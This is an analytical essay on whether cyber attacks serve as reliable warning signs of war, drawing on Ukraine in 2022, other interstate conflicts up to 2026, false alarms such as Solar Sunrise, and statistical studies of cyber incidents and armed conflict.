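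Neither man mentioned the cyber attacks when he explained what had shaped his forecast. They were speaking in late April 2022 and may have forgotten some of their reasons, though Graubard had written extensively about his forecasts as the crisis developed. Other forecasters did count the mid-February attacks as a sign of invasion, and compared them with those on Georgia in 2008. They also counted about a dozen other signs, including artillery moving into firing positions, a new bridge in Belarus near the border and the evacuation of embassies.

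Military analysts relied on similar evidence. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine Conflict Update 2* (2022) forecast that Russia would probably attack before 21 February, because it had deployed enough forces and used propaganda to prepare for an attack. Russia invaded on 24 February, only three days after that date.

### Were the attacks a clear warning?

Microsoft made the strongest case that the attacks were a clear warning. A section of its April 2022 report is headed "Destructive attacks signal imminent invasion", and the report's timeline shows attacks following each diplomatic failure and growing more destructive. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, quoted in Futuriom's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Mirrored in Cyberspace*, said the company detected a new round of destructive attacks several hours before missiles or tanks moved. Savage and Torruella thought the timing of the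 February attacks made coordination by the GRU likely. The change of pace is also hard to dismiss, since Ukraine suffered four major attacks in six weeks after four and a half years without one on the scale of NotPetya.

But several well-informed people writing at the time took the January attacks as a sign of something other than a full invasion. On 14 January, CEPA's article described a covert, "hybrid" campaign as more likely than an all-out invasion. Five days later, RANE wrote that Russia was unlikely to invade outright that year and would use cyber attacks as a deniable form of pressure, which the West was less likely to punish severely. Zagorodnyuk and colleagues also included cyber attacks in their main scenario, as part of a campaign to exhaust and demoralise Ukrainians.

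These analysts mostly doubted an invasion for other reasons, such as the harm it would do to Russia and the number of troops. The attacks were consistent with both their view and the view that war was coming, so they gave neither side much reason to change its mind. Even in hindsight, Microsoft suggests that the January attacks may have been meant to extract concessions from Ukraine. That would make them an attempt to win without a war, one of the three interpretations the Lonergans had offered that month.

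The opposite claim, that the attacks added little to the evidence from the troop build-up, is closer to the truth, but it overstates how clear that evidence was. Everyone could see the troops, but experts disagreed about their purpose. A sign of Putin's intentions would have been very useful in January 2022, but defaced websites were a poor one because Russia had hacked Ukraine for years, with and without a build-up on the border.

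HermeticWiper was better evidence, but its value depended on what someone already believed. If its likelihood ratio was 5, it would have raised a Metaculus forecaster's estimate of the chance of invasion from 89% to 98%, which would change few decisions. Someone who still thought Russia was bluffing might have gone from 30% to 68%, but they had about 12 hours left before the invasion, and first had to hear about the wiper and believe that Russia was behind it.

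The January attacks were a more reliable warning of further cyber attacks than of an invasion. The same day, CEPA predicted more attacks, and three major ones followed. After finding WhisperGate, Microsoft set up a secure line to Ukrainian cyber officials and used it to help them defend their networks, which would have been worth doing even if no invasion had followed.

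## Wars without earlier cyber attacks, and cyber attacks without a war

Russia and Ukraine are a single, unusual case, because Russian hackers had practised on Ukrainian networks for years. Elsewhere, most recent wars began without a comparable cyber attack beforehand, and several alarming cyber attacks led to no war.

### Choosing the wars

A fair test has to start from a list of wars compiled for another purpose. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) list is suitable because it has a low threshold of 25 deaths a year. *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* (Davies, Pettersson and Öberg, 2023) describes the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as the first large-scale war between states in 20 years, so most of the other entries are short border fights. Djibouti and Eritrea clashed for two days in 2008, according to UCDP's *Djibouti* page. *Armed Conflicts, 1946-2009*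 (Harbom and Wallensteen) lists no conflict between states for 2009. UCDP's *Kyrgyzstan* page covers fighting with Tajikistan in spring 2021 and in September 2022, when almost 150 people died in four days.

OPB names all eight conflicts between states in 2025: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Israel's conflicts in Syria and in Yemen, and the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthis. The three in Syria and Yemen have no clear first strike in 2025 because the bombing had started earlier. SIPRI leaves those three out and adds the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, so the table would be somewhat different with another dataset.

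The table below also includes four outbreaks that are not on Uppsala's lists. One side in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 was an unrecognised republic, Hamas is not a state, and the two American operations of 2026 came after the latest annual count. The table leaves out some smaller border wars, such as the one between Sudan and South Sudan in 2012.

| Outbreak | First strike | Disruptive incident publicly known beforehand | Lead time | Cyber attack with the strike or after it |
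|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djibouti and Eritrea | June 2008 | None known | – | None known |
| Nagorno-Karabakh | 27 September 2020 | Volunteer hackers on both sides trade attacks during border clashes in July | About ten weeks | After: defacements of Armenian sites |
| Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan | April 2021 | None known | – | None known |
| Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan | 14 September 2022 | None known | – | None known |
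| Hamas and Israel | 7 October 2023 | Nothing beyond the usual level | – | Within minutes |
| India and Pakistan | 7 May 2025 | Pro-Pakistani hackers deface Indian sites | About a week | With and after |
| Israel and Iran | 13 June 2025 | Hackers claim to have cut off communications on 116 Iranian ships | About 12 weeks | After: four days |
| Thailand and Cambodia | 24 July 2025 | Cambodian volunteers flood Thai government sites | About eight weeks | After |
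| Afghanistan and Pakistan | October 2025 | None known | – | None known |
| United States and Venezuela | 3 January 2026 | Attack on the state oil company, author unproven | 19 days | With: power cut in Caracas |
| United States and Israel against Iran | 28 February 2026 | Unknown hackers interrupt Iranian state television | 41 days | With: attacks on communications and sensors |

For the poorer countries, "none known" is weak evidence that no cyber attack preceded the war. Few people monitor networks in Djibouti or Tajikistan, and an army there has less to gain from hacking. Even so, cyber incidents can't serve as a warning of war in countries where they would not occur or would go unnoticed.

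### Attackers who wanted surprise

Neither website defacements nor denial-of-service attacks gave warning of the Hamas assault on Israel on 7 October 2023. *Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025) took defacements from five archives where hackers report their own work, and denial-of-service attacks from a worldwide set of decoy servers. It found almost no defacements of Israeli sites in the weeks before the assault. A wave of them began a few hours afterwards, and the daily count peaked at nearly 140 on 19 October. Denial-of-service attacks on Israel had been steady for the two months before the assault.

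The decoys detect only one kind of flooding attack, and hackers don't report everything they deface, but the order of events is clear. Vu and colleagues had found the same rapid surge after the invasion of Ukraine. Amateur hackers mostly react to wars they have heard about in the news, and their interest fades quickly. About three weeks after the assault, only around five people were still defacing Israeli sites.

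Derek Ray, a US Air Force officer writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, puts the first cyber attack by Hamas 12 minutes after the ground assault began. He thinks Hamas held back cyber attacks until then to keep the assault a surprise, which almost certainly made it more effective. Outsiders acting on their own could also have reacted to the news within 12 minutes, so the timing alone does not prove that Hamas planned the cyber attack.

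Israel seems to have made a similar choice in June 2025. Ray writes that it appeared to wait nearly a week after its first air strikes on Iran before any major cyber attack. The delay was slightly shorter if one counts the 17 June attack on Iran's Bank Sepah, which the pro-Israeli group Predatory Sparrow claimed. The closest thing to an earlier warning came in mid-March, when another group, Lab Dookhtegan, claimed to have cut off communications on 116 Iranian ships. Nobody could have inferred a date in June from that claim. Hackers had also disrupted Iranian petrol stations in 2021 and 2023 and steel plants in 2022, and no Israeli air campaign followed within 90 days.

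### Volunteers who join a quarrel

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. Within about a week, pro-Pakistani hackers were defacing Indian websites, including those of schools for soldiers' children. India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May.

In this case, the hackers sympathised with the country that was about to be attacked. Anyone who took a cyber attack on India as a sign that Pakistan would attack first would have expected the wrong country to strike. The cyber attack was an accurate sign of trouble between the two countries, but a redundant one, since 26 people were already dead and Indian leaders were publicly promising retaliation.

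The same thing happened between Thailand and Cambodia. A Cambodian soldier died in a border clash on 28 May 2025, Cambodian volunteers began flooding Thai government sites with traffic around the same time, and heavy fighting broke out on 24 July. Armenian and Azerbaijani hackers also traded attacks during the border clashes of July 2020, before Azerbaijan's offensive that September. In all three cases, the shooting that provoked the cyber attacks was a better indicator of the later fighting than the cyber attacks were.

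An internet outage can be a misleading warning sign. Afghanistan lost internet access nationwide for two days at the end of September 2025, less than two weeks before heavy fighting with Pakistan. Most observers thought the Taliban government had ordered the shutdown. An automated monitor that treated any national outage as a possible attack would have appeared to predict the fighting, even though the outage was probably not an attack.

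### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

The American raid on Venezuela comes closest to the pattern in Ukraine. On 15 December 2025 the state oil company, PDVSA, announced a cyber attack and blamed the United States. The company's administrative systems failed and tankers had to wait to load. Nineteen days later, US forces struck Caracas and seized President Nicolás Maduro.

Press reports at the time described the PDVSA attack as ransomware, and no independent investigator has tied it to the US government. If the US was behind it, the attack may have been part of an economic campaign against Venezuelan oil, since US forces had seized a tanker on 10 December. US military activity was a much stronger warning of the raid than the PDVSA attack. American forces had been destroying boats in the region since September, and an aircraft carrier had arrived in November. During the raid, the lights went out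 in much of Caracas, and President Trump hinted that American technical skill was responsible.

Eight weeks after the raid, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said afterwards that cyber and space forces had moved first, disrupting Iranian communications and sensors. This fits the theory that hacking complements force, but the public learned of the disruption only after the bombing began. The best-known earlier incident was in January, when hackers interrupted state television broadcasts to show footage of Iran's exiled crown prince. Iran had just put down mass protests, so domestic opponents were at least as likely to be responsible as a foreign military.

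### How many misses there were

Two of the 11 outbreaks followed a publicly known disruptive incident within 30 days, and six did so within 90. The 90-day figure depends on counting almost anything as an incident, including a defaced school website and an unconfirmed claim about ships. Hostile neighbours also have such incidents in many quiet periods.

For Ukraine, the count included only major attacks that a government or security company blamed on the state that later invaded. By that standard, PDVSA is the only success, and it is doubtful because only Venezuela blamed Washington. Laplace's rule of succession turns one success in 11 into an estimate of 15%. An indicator that appears before 15% of wars can still be informative when it appears. For example, if major attacks occur in 3% of quiet 90-day periods between ordinary rivals, the likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise a 30% chance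 of war to about 68%.

The absence of a major cyber attack is very weak evidence that war isn't coming. With the same figures, 85% of run-ups to war and 97% of quiet periods contain no major attack, so 90 days without one lowers the chance of war only from 30% to 27%. Anyone who waited for a "cyber pulse" before expecting war would have missed nearly all of these wars.

### Solar Sunrise

The best-documented false alarm began on 3 February 1998, when US Air Force monitors noticed an intruder in a computer at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. Over the next three weeks, intruders got into unclassified Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps systems around the country. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise because the intruders were exploiting a weakness in the Solaris operating system.

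The intruders used much the same simple method each time. They scanned for machines with a known flaw that already had a fix, and used the flaw to take control. They then planted a program that collected other users' passwords, and came back later to retrieve them. They damaged little, so by a strict definition this was an intrusion rather than a disruptive incident. Officials feared disruption because some of the machines belonged to the logistics and administrative networks that the armed forces would need to send troops abroad.

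Saddam Hussein was obstructing UN weapons inspectors at the time, and the United States was sending ships, aircraft and troops to the Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq. Some of the intruders' traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, which made an Iraqi connection look more plausible. Military officials had also recently been alarmed by a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a National Security Agency team showed how easily hackers could get into Pentagon networks. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, described the intrusions as the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen, and President Clinton received a briefing on them.

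On 25 February, FBI agents searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California. Iraq was not involved. The boys had routed their connections through other people's computers, including the Emirati provider's, to hide their location. Their mentor was an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, whom Israeli police arrested in March.

Officials had good reason to consider Iraq, because it had a motive, the timing fitted, and the internet route seemed to point to the region. But an uninvolved hacker could have left the same clues. Because of the crisis, Iraq's motive and the timing would have fitted any intrusion that month, and the route taken by a hacker who is hiding is weak evidence of where the hacker lives.

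The diplomatic crisis ended on 23 February, when Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, signed an agreement with Iraq, two days before the FBI searched the boys' homes. If the United States had needed to decide that month whether Iraq was attacking its networks, it would have decided with the wrong suspect in mind. American and British aircraft did bomb Iraq in December 1998, so a test with a one-year window would count the two Californian schoolboys' intrusions as a correct warning of war.

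### Attacks in crises that passed

No state was involved in Solar Sunrise. The indicator faces a harder test when a hostile government carries out a destructive cyber attack during a crisis and no war follows. This has happened to South Korea at least once. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in February 2013 and in March declared the 1953 armistice void. On 20 March, a wiper destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters. Official investigators blamed North Korea three weeks later. The crisis faded over the spring without a military attack.

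By the definitions used for Ukraine, that is a clear false alarm, and it happened while the other political indicators were also at their worst. South Korea had an earlier false alarm in July 2009, when floods of traffic blocked government websites there and in the United States. Harbom and Wallensteen found no conflict between states anywhere that year.

Estonia in 2007 is the most cited case. The attacks over the Soviet war memorial lasted about three weeks and hit government, media and banking sites. Estonian courts convicted one person, a student living in Estonia. *Modern Conflict Begins Long Before Tanks Cross Borders* (Sula, 2026) places Estonia in a series with Georgia, Crimea and Ukraine to show that cyber and political pressure shape the conditions for later military action. Russian troops followed in the other three cases, but they have not entered Estonia in the 19 years since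 the attacks. Estonia had joined NATO in 2004, which may explain the difference, and if it does, a forecaster needs to know about the alliance and can learn little from the attack.

The attack on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 was more dangerous than the one that blocked websites in Estonia. The attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a heating plant that serves almost half a million customers. They damaged control equipment, and operators lost contact with the wind and solar farms, but the electricity stayed on. Russia did not attack Poland militarily in the following 90 days.

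An attacker planning to invade Poland would have had reason to save its access to the power system for the first day of the invasion. The attacker instead used wipers on that system in midwinter, which would have been easy to read as preparation because Poland is a NATO state that borders Ukraine.

### The French supermarket attacks

On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, hackers took over the controls that defrost commercial refrigerators in French shops. According to Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026), they reached more than 700 sites, started fires in at least 15 places and destroyed food worth tens of millions of euros.

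On 9 November, French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for cyberattacks on fridges and called the operation the first large-scale cyber sabotage on French soil, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation into Shahid Kaveh, one of the Guards' cyber units. Iran denied responsibility. Similar attacks hit more than 100 shops in at least ten other European countries in early November, but Newsweek reports that it is unclear whether the same hackers were behind them.

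If France is right, the attack came more than seven months into a war that France had not started. Clément Therme, an Iran specialist quoted in The Straits Times' *France supermarket hack marks new phase in Iran’s shadow war, say analysts* (2026), calls it "horizontal escalation", meaning that Iran was spreading the conflict to new places and civilian targets. A European security source told the same reporters that Iran had warned several countries of consequences in Europe if the United States and Israel resumed major bombing. On this reading, the hack was a threat meant to prevent military action, and would be evidence that Iran feared an attack rather than planned one.

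That makes it hard to classify the attack as a correct or false warning. Iran did not use armed force against France in the following 30 days. But if the bombing of Iran resumed in December, someone could count the October attack as a correct warning, even though Iran would be the хacker and also the target of the bombing. Anyone testing whether cyber attacks warn of military action therefore has to specify in advance which state is expected to strike which.

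### The outages of November 2026

Some events that look like cyber attacks are not. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that neither the government nor the companies had found evidence of a cyber attack or a link between the failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching software flaws.

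France accused Iran on 9 November, and on 10 November the US military withdrew aircraft from a British base after reports of Iranian plots. Anyone who expected Iranian retaliation to begin with hacking could have mistaken the coincidence in timing for a sign of it. Adding to the confusion, JPMorgan confirmed the same month that hackers had broken into one of its suppliers, a separate breach that exposed marketing data.

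Officials may still find a hostile cause for one of the failures. But large systems fail often, and the chance that several will fail in the same week is much higher than most people expect. A warning system that counts unexplained outages as incidents will therefore raise more false alarms as economies depend on fewer, larger technology companies.

### How slow attribution weakens a warning

A cyber incident is weaker evidence of coming war when nobody knows who caused it. The earlier example assumed that the culprit was known, and that a rival's hackers cause an incident in 90% of run-ups to war and 30% of quiet periods. Suppose that criminals also cause similar incidents in half of all periods, whether or not war is coming. At least one incident, from either source, then occurs in 95% of run-ups to war and 65% of quiet periods. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.5, so an incident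 of unknown origin raises a 30% chance of war to 39% instead of 56%.

The rest of the increase has to wait until the investigation is finished. Investigators took about three weeks in the Solar Sunrise and South Korean cases and four weeks in the French one. The longest useful lead times were 20 days in Georgia, 19 in Venezuela and 41 in Ukraine, so a four-week investigation would have finished before the fighting only in Ukraine.

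Investigators can work faster, but they then make more mistakes. The day after the 2013 wiper attack, South Korean officials traced it to an internet address in China. A day later they withdrew the claim, because the address belonged to a computer inside one of the banks that the attackers had hit. The dates of public accusations also exaggerate how long governments take to identify the culprit. Ministers may know well before they say so, and may wait for allies, evidence they can publish or a suitable occasion. Barrot, for example, spoke at a meeting of G7 foreign ministers.

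Identifying the country behind an attack may not be enough for a warning either. In Poland, Prime Minister Donald Tusk pointed to groups linked to Russian intelligence within 17 days. ESET then named Sandworm, which belongs to military intelligence, while Poland's computer emergency team connected the attackers' equipment to a group that others associate with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. A month after the attack, experts agreed that Russia was responsible but disagreed about which agency had carried it out. That detail mattered most for warning, because an operation by military intelligence might more plausibly belong to a war plan than one by the FSB.

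### Does sabotage in Europe mean a wider war?

Since 2022, people working for Russia have set fires, planted explosives and damaged railways across Europe, alongside extensive hacking. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report on Russian-backed volunteers who target utilities in 20 NATO countries. Russia denies all of this. Most of the physical sabotage falls outside the definition of a cyber incident, but analysts also infer from it that military action may be coming, and they disagree about whether that inference is sound.

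Some writers see Russia's hybrid attacks in Europe as preparation for a larger war. Cederbaum (2026), in *Russia Escalating Hybrid Attacks Across Europe*, says that one aim is to test defences while Russia considers whether to move to open armed conflict. RUSI's *Russian Sabotage of NATO Infrastructure* describes a covert war that probes the alliance's red lines and weak points. Burchell (2026), in *The Danger of Standing Still*, argues that the campaign reflects a bolder Russia as well as setbacks in Ukraine.

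Others see the sabotage as a way to put pressure on Ukraine's supporters. *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), says Russia aims to destabilise governments, erode public support for Ukraine and weaken the collective response of NATO and the EU. A newer IISS paper, summarised in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026), attributes the focus on Germany and Poland to their role in supplying Ukraine. It also finds that the campaign has failed so far, because European governments have kept up their aid and increased their defence spending by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025.

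The targets do not show whether saboteurs want to disrupt military aid to Ukraine or prepare for a wider war. More than half of the incidents in the year to September 2026 were confirmed attacks on the arms industry, transport or energy. A railway through Poland carries weapons to Ukraine today and would carry NATO reinforcements in a wider war, so a saboteur with either aim would choose it.

The trend is not much more help, because the counts differ so much. The IISS found a 16% rise in sabotage in the year to September 2026. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports that the risk company Dragonfly found a 62% rise in Russian-linked attacks of all kinds. In the IISS data, arson doubled from seven cases (7% of all recorded incidents) to 14 (16%), and explosives cases rose from four (4%) to 11 (12%). These shares imply that the total fell from about 100 incidents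 to about 90, so Russia's agents seem to be carrying out fewer but more violent operations.

Counts of Russian sabotage have also gone down. The researcher Seth Jones, cited in Small Wars Journal (2025), found only four acts or attempted acts in the first half of 2025. The article suggests that better policing and the expulsion of Russian intelligence officers may explain part of the drop, though this is hard to prove. If Russia were steadily building up to war, the sabotage should not have dropped like this unless Europe had disrupted it.

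The IISS identifies three waves: 55 incidents from November 2024 to March 2025, 61 from September to December 2025, and 25 in August and September 2026. Neither of the first two was followed within 90 days by open war between Russia and a NATO state, so anyone who took each as a warning of war in that period has had two false alarms. But supporters of the preparation theory don't have to accept a 90-day limit. Cederbaum looks two years ahead, and Sula writes of activities that unfold over months or years. Over periods that long, the theory may be true but not help a government decide when to act.

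Sabotage could also cause a war that nobody had planned. *War Without End* (Greene, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes Russia's shadow war as "biased toward escalation" and warns of a growing risk of inadvertent escalation. Henry Wilkinson of Dragonfly told Cole that signs of lethal intent are increasing and that a death could be a significant escalation. The risk of an unplanned war is a stronger argument for concern than the idea of a hidden timetable, because it requires no assumption about Moscow's plans. Governments can also act on it by stopping attacks that might kill people and agreeing beforehand how they would respond if one did.

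An end to the fighting in Ukraine would distinguish between the two theories better than any count so far. If sabotage is meant to stop aid, it should fall once the aid no longer matters, whereas sabotage meant to prepare for war with NATO should continue and shift towards the ports, bridges and fuel depots that reinforcements would use.

The outcome of the most recent incidents is not yet known. As of 5 December 2026, the 90-day period after the latest wave of sabotage had more than three weeks left, and the one after the French supermarket attacks ran until 10 January 2027.

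## Statistical studies of cyber incidents and armed conflict

Case histories depend on which incidents people remember. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing a full dataset of cyber incidents with records of armed conflict. Most who have done so found little connection between the two, but few of them looked at the weeks before a war, the period that matters for a warning.

### Rival states over a decade

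The most relevant figures come from a blog post, *Cyber Spillover* (Maness, 2014). Maness and Brandon Valeriano checked their list of 110 cyber incidents between states from 2001 to 2011 and found three connected to a militarised dispute (a threat, display or use of force). The cyber incident came before the dispute only in Georgia in 2008. The other two cases involved the quarrel between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and Syrian defacements of the US State Department's website early in the Syrian civil war.

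Even the Georgian case is doubtful as a warning. Maness describes a series of attacks during the August war, and the first concerted attack came after the fighting had begun. None of the 110 incidents gave warning of a dispute, unless the July attack on the president's website counts.

One in 110 is 0.9%, close to the 1946–1992 rate of about 0.8% per 90 days for neighbours and pairs that include a major power. The comparison is rough, because the post gives no time limit and the two figures cover different decades and pairs. But it suggests that a cyber incident barely changed the chance of a dispute. The data can't rule out a modest increase. With one success in 110, Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1.8%, about double the 1946–1992 rate.

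Maness and Valeriano examined whether cyber disputes lead to conventional ones. They discounted the 2008 Russia-Georgia war partly because Russia did not need cyberattacks to win. That objection matters less for warning, because a cyber incident can be a useful indicator without causing the war or affecting its outcome.

Kostyuk and Gartzke combined a dataset of cyber incidents between rivals, which Valeriano and Maness had helped to build, with a standard list of militarised disputes. Their method separates cases in which states hack and fight at the same time from cases in which one follows the other, so it can show whether hacking tends to precede fighting. They found that rivals mostly used cyber operations and military force independently between 2000 and 2010.

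Statistical research has found an indirect link between cyber and conventional conflict through internet access. As a country's access grows, it becomes more likely to take part in cyber conflict and less likely to take part in conventional conflict. Ranking countries by how often hackers attack them therefore tends to put rich, well-connected and fairly peaceful countries at the top, so forecasters have to compare the frequency of attacks on each country with that country's own past instead.

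Kostyuk and Gartzke describe an overall pattern with a few notable exceptions. The exceptions could be the cases that matter most for warning, but they help only if a forecaster can recognise them in advance. The study also covers just 11 years. At Clauset's long-run rate, only about six wars between states would begin in that time, so the result must rest mainly on threats, shows of force and small clashes.

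Clipea cites a network analysis of rivals from 2000 to 2014, which also found that two rival states seldom used both hacking and physical force against each other. Russia used the two about equally, the United States relied more on force, and China relied more on hacking. If those habits have lasted, a Chinese hack is weaker evidence of coming military action than a Russian one. But the analysis pooled all the years, so it can't show whether hacking or force came first.

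### Day by day in Ukraine and Syria

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017), in *Invisible Digital Front*, studied a single conflict much more closely. They collected data on 1,841 cyber attacks connected with the fighting in Ukraine between August 2013 and February 2016, and on 26,289 acts of violence in the Donbas from February 2014 onwards. The cyber attack data came from news reports, hackers' announcements and traffic measurements by Arbor Networks. To limit false reports, they kept only events that appeared in more than one source.

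They turned these records into four daily counts: violence by each side and cyber attacks by each side. They then fitted a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each count from the recent past of all four. With a lag of one day, the equation for rebel violence would look like this:

rebel violence today = a × rebel violence yesterday + b × government violence yesterday + c × rebel cyber attacks yesterday + d × government cyber attacks yesterday + other factors + error

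The other factors include elections, ceasefires, holidays and a steady trend over time. To test whether rebel hacking helps to predict rebel violence, the researcher fits the equation with and without the term containing c. If the predictions get clearly worse without it, statisticians say that rebel hacking "Granger-causes" rebel violence, after the economist Clive Granger. Despite its name, the test measures prediction rather than cause, so it is well suited to judging an indicator.

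The table gives the results for the most intense phase of the war, from May 2014 to February 2015. A larger F-statistic means the earlier events improved the prediction more. The p-value is the chance of an F-statistic at least that large if there were no link.

| Earlier events | Later events | F-statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel violence | Government violence | 40.26 | Below 0.01 |
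| Government violence | Rebel violence | 12.29 | Below 0.01 |
| Rebel cyber attacks | Rebel violence | 2.70 | 0.10 |
| Government-side cyber attacks | Rebel violence | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Government-side cyber attacks | Government violence | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Rebel cyber attacks | Government violence | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Violence by one side helped predict violence by the other, but cyber attacks did not clearly help predict either side's violence. The strongest of the four cyber results, for rebel hacking before rebel violence, is the closest to the "hack, then attack" pattern, but it is still weak. If there were no real link, four independent tests would still have about a 34% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.10 or lower. Over 30 days, rebel hacking accounted for less than 1% of the variation in rebel violence, while government violence accounted for 12%. The fighting did not predict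 the hacking either.

Kostyuk and Zhukov found similar results for Syria, where they compared 682 cyber attacks with 9,282 acts of violence between March 2011 and July 2016. They treated the war as one between the government and its main opponents, so they may have missed links involving other groups or foreign states.

The Ukrainian result held when only Russian or only Ukrainian news sources were used, and when different types of attack were analyzed separately. Weekly counts over almost two years gave less clear results, with a few tests linking hacking and fighting, in both directions. With so many tests, some links would appear by chance, but there may also be a slow connection that daily counts miss.

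A more serious limit is that a single pro-Kyiv volunteer group, the Ukrainian Cyber Forces, carried out 76% of the attacks, while Russian state-sponsored groups carried out only 13%. The volunteers' leader, Eugene Dokukin, said he had offered to cooperate with Ukraine's security service, without success. The study is therefore good evidence about volunteers but much weaker evidence about an intelligence service preparing for an invasion.

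Kostyuk and Zhukov's study also provides little evidence about how wars begin. The first burst of hacking they describe, by the pro-Russian group CyberBerkut, came in early March 2014, after armed men had seized Crimea's parliament. They could not test the Georgian case because the five-day war provided too little variation.

*Strategic Interdependence* (Kostyuk, Lindsay and colleagues, 2026) suggests that cyber and military operations are not always independent. It compares daily internet outages in different parts of Ukraine in 2022 and 2023 with the type of fighting in each place. Outages were more likely during mobile offensives than when the front was static. An advancing army gains from confusing the defenders, while dug-in armies often want the network intact so they can coordinate and spy.

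If this is right, an average over a whole war can hide a link that exists mainly during attacks. Invasions usually open with a mobile offensive, so disruption should be common then. But Kostyuk and colleagues connect the disruption to speed and surprise, which suggests that it would come in the first hours of an attack rather than the weeks before it. Outages are also an imperfect measure of hacking, since heavy fighting can accidentally damage networks.

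### A worldwide correlation

Clipea's *Visualizing Hybrid Threat Dynamics* appears at first to show a much stronger connection. It compares the 2,250 incidents in the European Repository of Cyber Incidents with 1,519,411 events in ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. The monthly worldwide counts from January 2020 to April 2025 had a correlation of about 0.59, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two counts rise and fall in perfect proportion.

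Two counts that both grow over time will be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. Suppose recorded cyber incidents rise steadily from 20 to 50 a month over those 64 months, while conflict events rise from 19,000 to 29,000 a month. Suppose also that each count varies randomly around its trend, typically by about 7 incidents or 2,400 events, independently of the other. The expected correlation is about 0.59, the same as Clipea's figure.

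A researcher can remove a steady trend by correlating month-to-month changes instead of totals. In this invented example, the correlation would then be close to zero. Clipea acknowledges that parallel upward trends may explain part of the real figure. Such trends have ordinary causes, including wider internet use, fuller reporting and ACLED's addition of Canada and Australia in 2021.

The results for different kinds of event fit the explanation that a shared trend produces the correlations. Cyber incidents had a correlation of 0.68 with remote violence, such as air strikes and shelling, and 0.45 with battles, but only 0.01 with protests. Clipea suggests that the number of protests stayed fairly stable in many countries, and a count without a trend should show no such correlation.

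Disruptive incidents correlated more strongly with conflict (0.64) than thefts did (0.35). This gives some support for concentrating on disruption, unless the gap only reflects how fast each category grew.

The worldwide count also mixes unrelated events, so a hack on an American ministry and a battle in Sudan raise the two totals in the same month. Most of the correlation disappears for single countries. It was about 0.04 for Ukraine as a target, 0.01 for Russia and −0.21 for the United States.

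Clipea also looked at countries as attackers, and only Iran stood out, at 0.45. But she compared each country's hacking abroad with violence inside its own borders, so Russia's figure of 0.02 doesn't measure whether Russian hacking accompanies Russian attacks on Ukraine.

A strong correlation between cyber incidents and violence in the same month would not show which came first. A monthly count treats the attacks on Ukrainian banks on 15 February 2022, which gave nine days' warning of the invasion, the same as an attack on 26 February, which would have given none. The January defacements gave the longest warning, but they don't strengthen the correlation because they happened in a different month from the invasion. To study warning, a researcher would have to compare each month's incidents with the next month's violence, and check whether that link is stronger than the link between each month's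 violence and the next month's incidents.

The low Ukrainian figure has a similar weakness. January and February 2022 are only two of the 64 months, so even a sharp rise in hacking just before the invasion would barely affect it.

### FireEye's malware traffic

Other researchers have claimed to see a warning in the data. In August 2014, FireEye analyst Kevin Thompson told MIT Technology Review (2014), "We can see the digital equivalent of troops on the border." Kenneth Geers, who had just left FireEye, said that malware traffic had risen in Russia and Ukraine before the Crimean crisis. A similar rise appeared in traffic to Israel as it went to war with Hamas in Gaza.

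*Leviathan* (Geers, Thompson and Pidwa, 2014) analyzes more than 30 million "callbacks" from January 2013 to June 2014, using records shared by FireEye's customers. A callback is a message from an infected computer to a server that the attacker uses to control it. The paper ranks countries by how many callbacks their servers received. The rankings for some of the months in its table are as follows.

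| | June 2013 | Oct. 2013 | Dec. 2013 | Jan. 2014 | Feb. 2014 | March 2014 | April 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7th | 7th | 8th | 6th | 7th | 3rd | 4th |
| Ukraine | 16th | 10th | 10th | 10th | 9th | 9th | 8th |

Russia's big jump in the rankings came in March 2014, after the seizure of Crimea's parliament on 27 February. In February, Russia ranked no higher than it had in June 2013. Ukraine climbed before the seizure, but most of its rise had occurred by October 2013, before the mass protests in Kyiv began. The paper calls the rise "simultaneous" with the growing conflict, a more modest claim than the one about troops on the border.

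Countries with no war also saw large increases. Between February and March 2014, the number of countries sending callbacks to Croatia and to Lithuania rose by 12 each, compared with 10 for Ukraine and 8 for Russia. An analyst using this measure as a warning would have ranked Croatia and Lithuania above Ukraine and Russia. FireEye's data also grew throughout the period, so some increases may only reflect better coverage.

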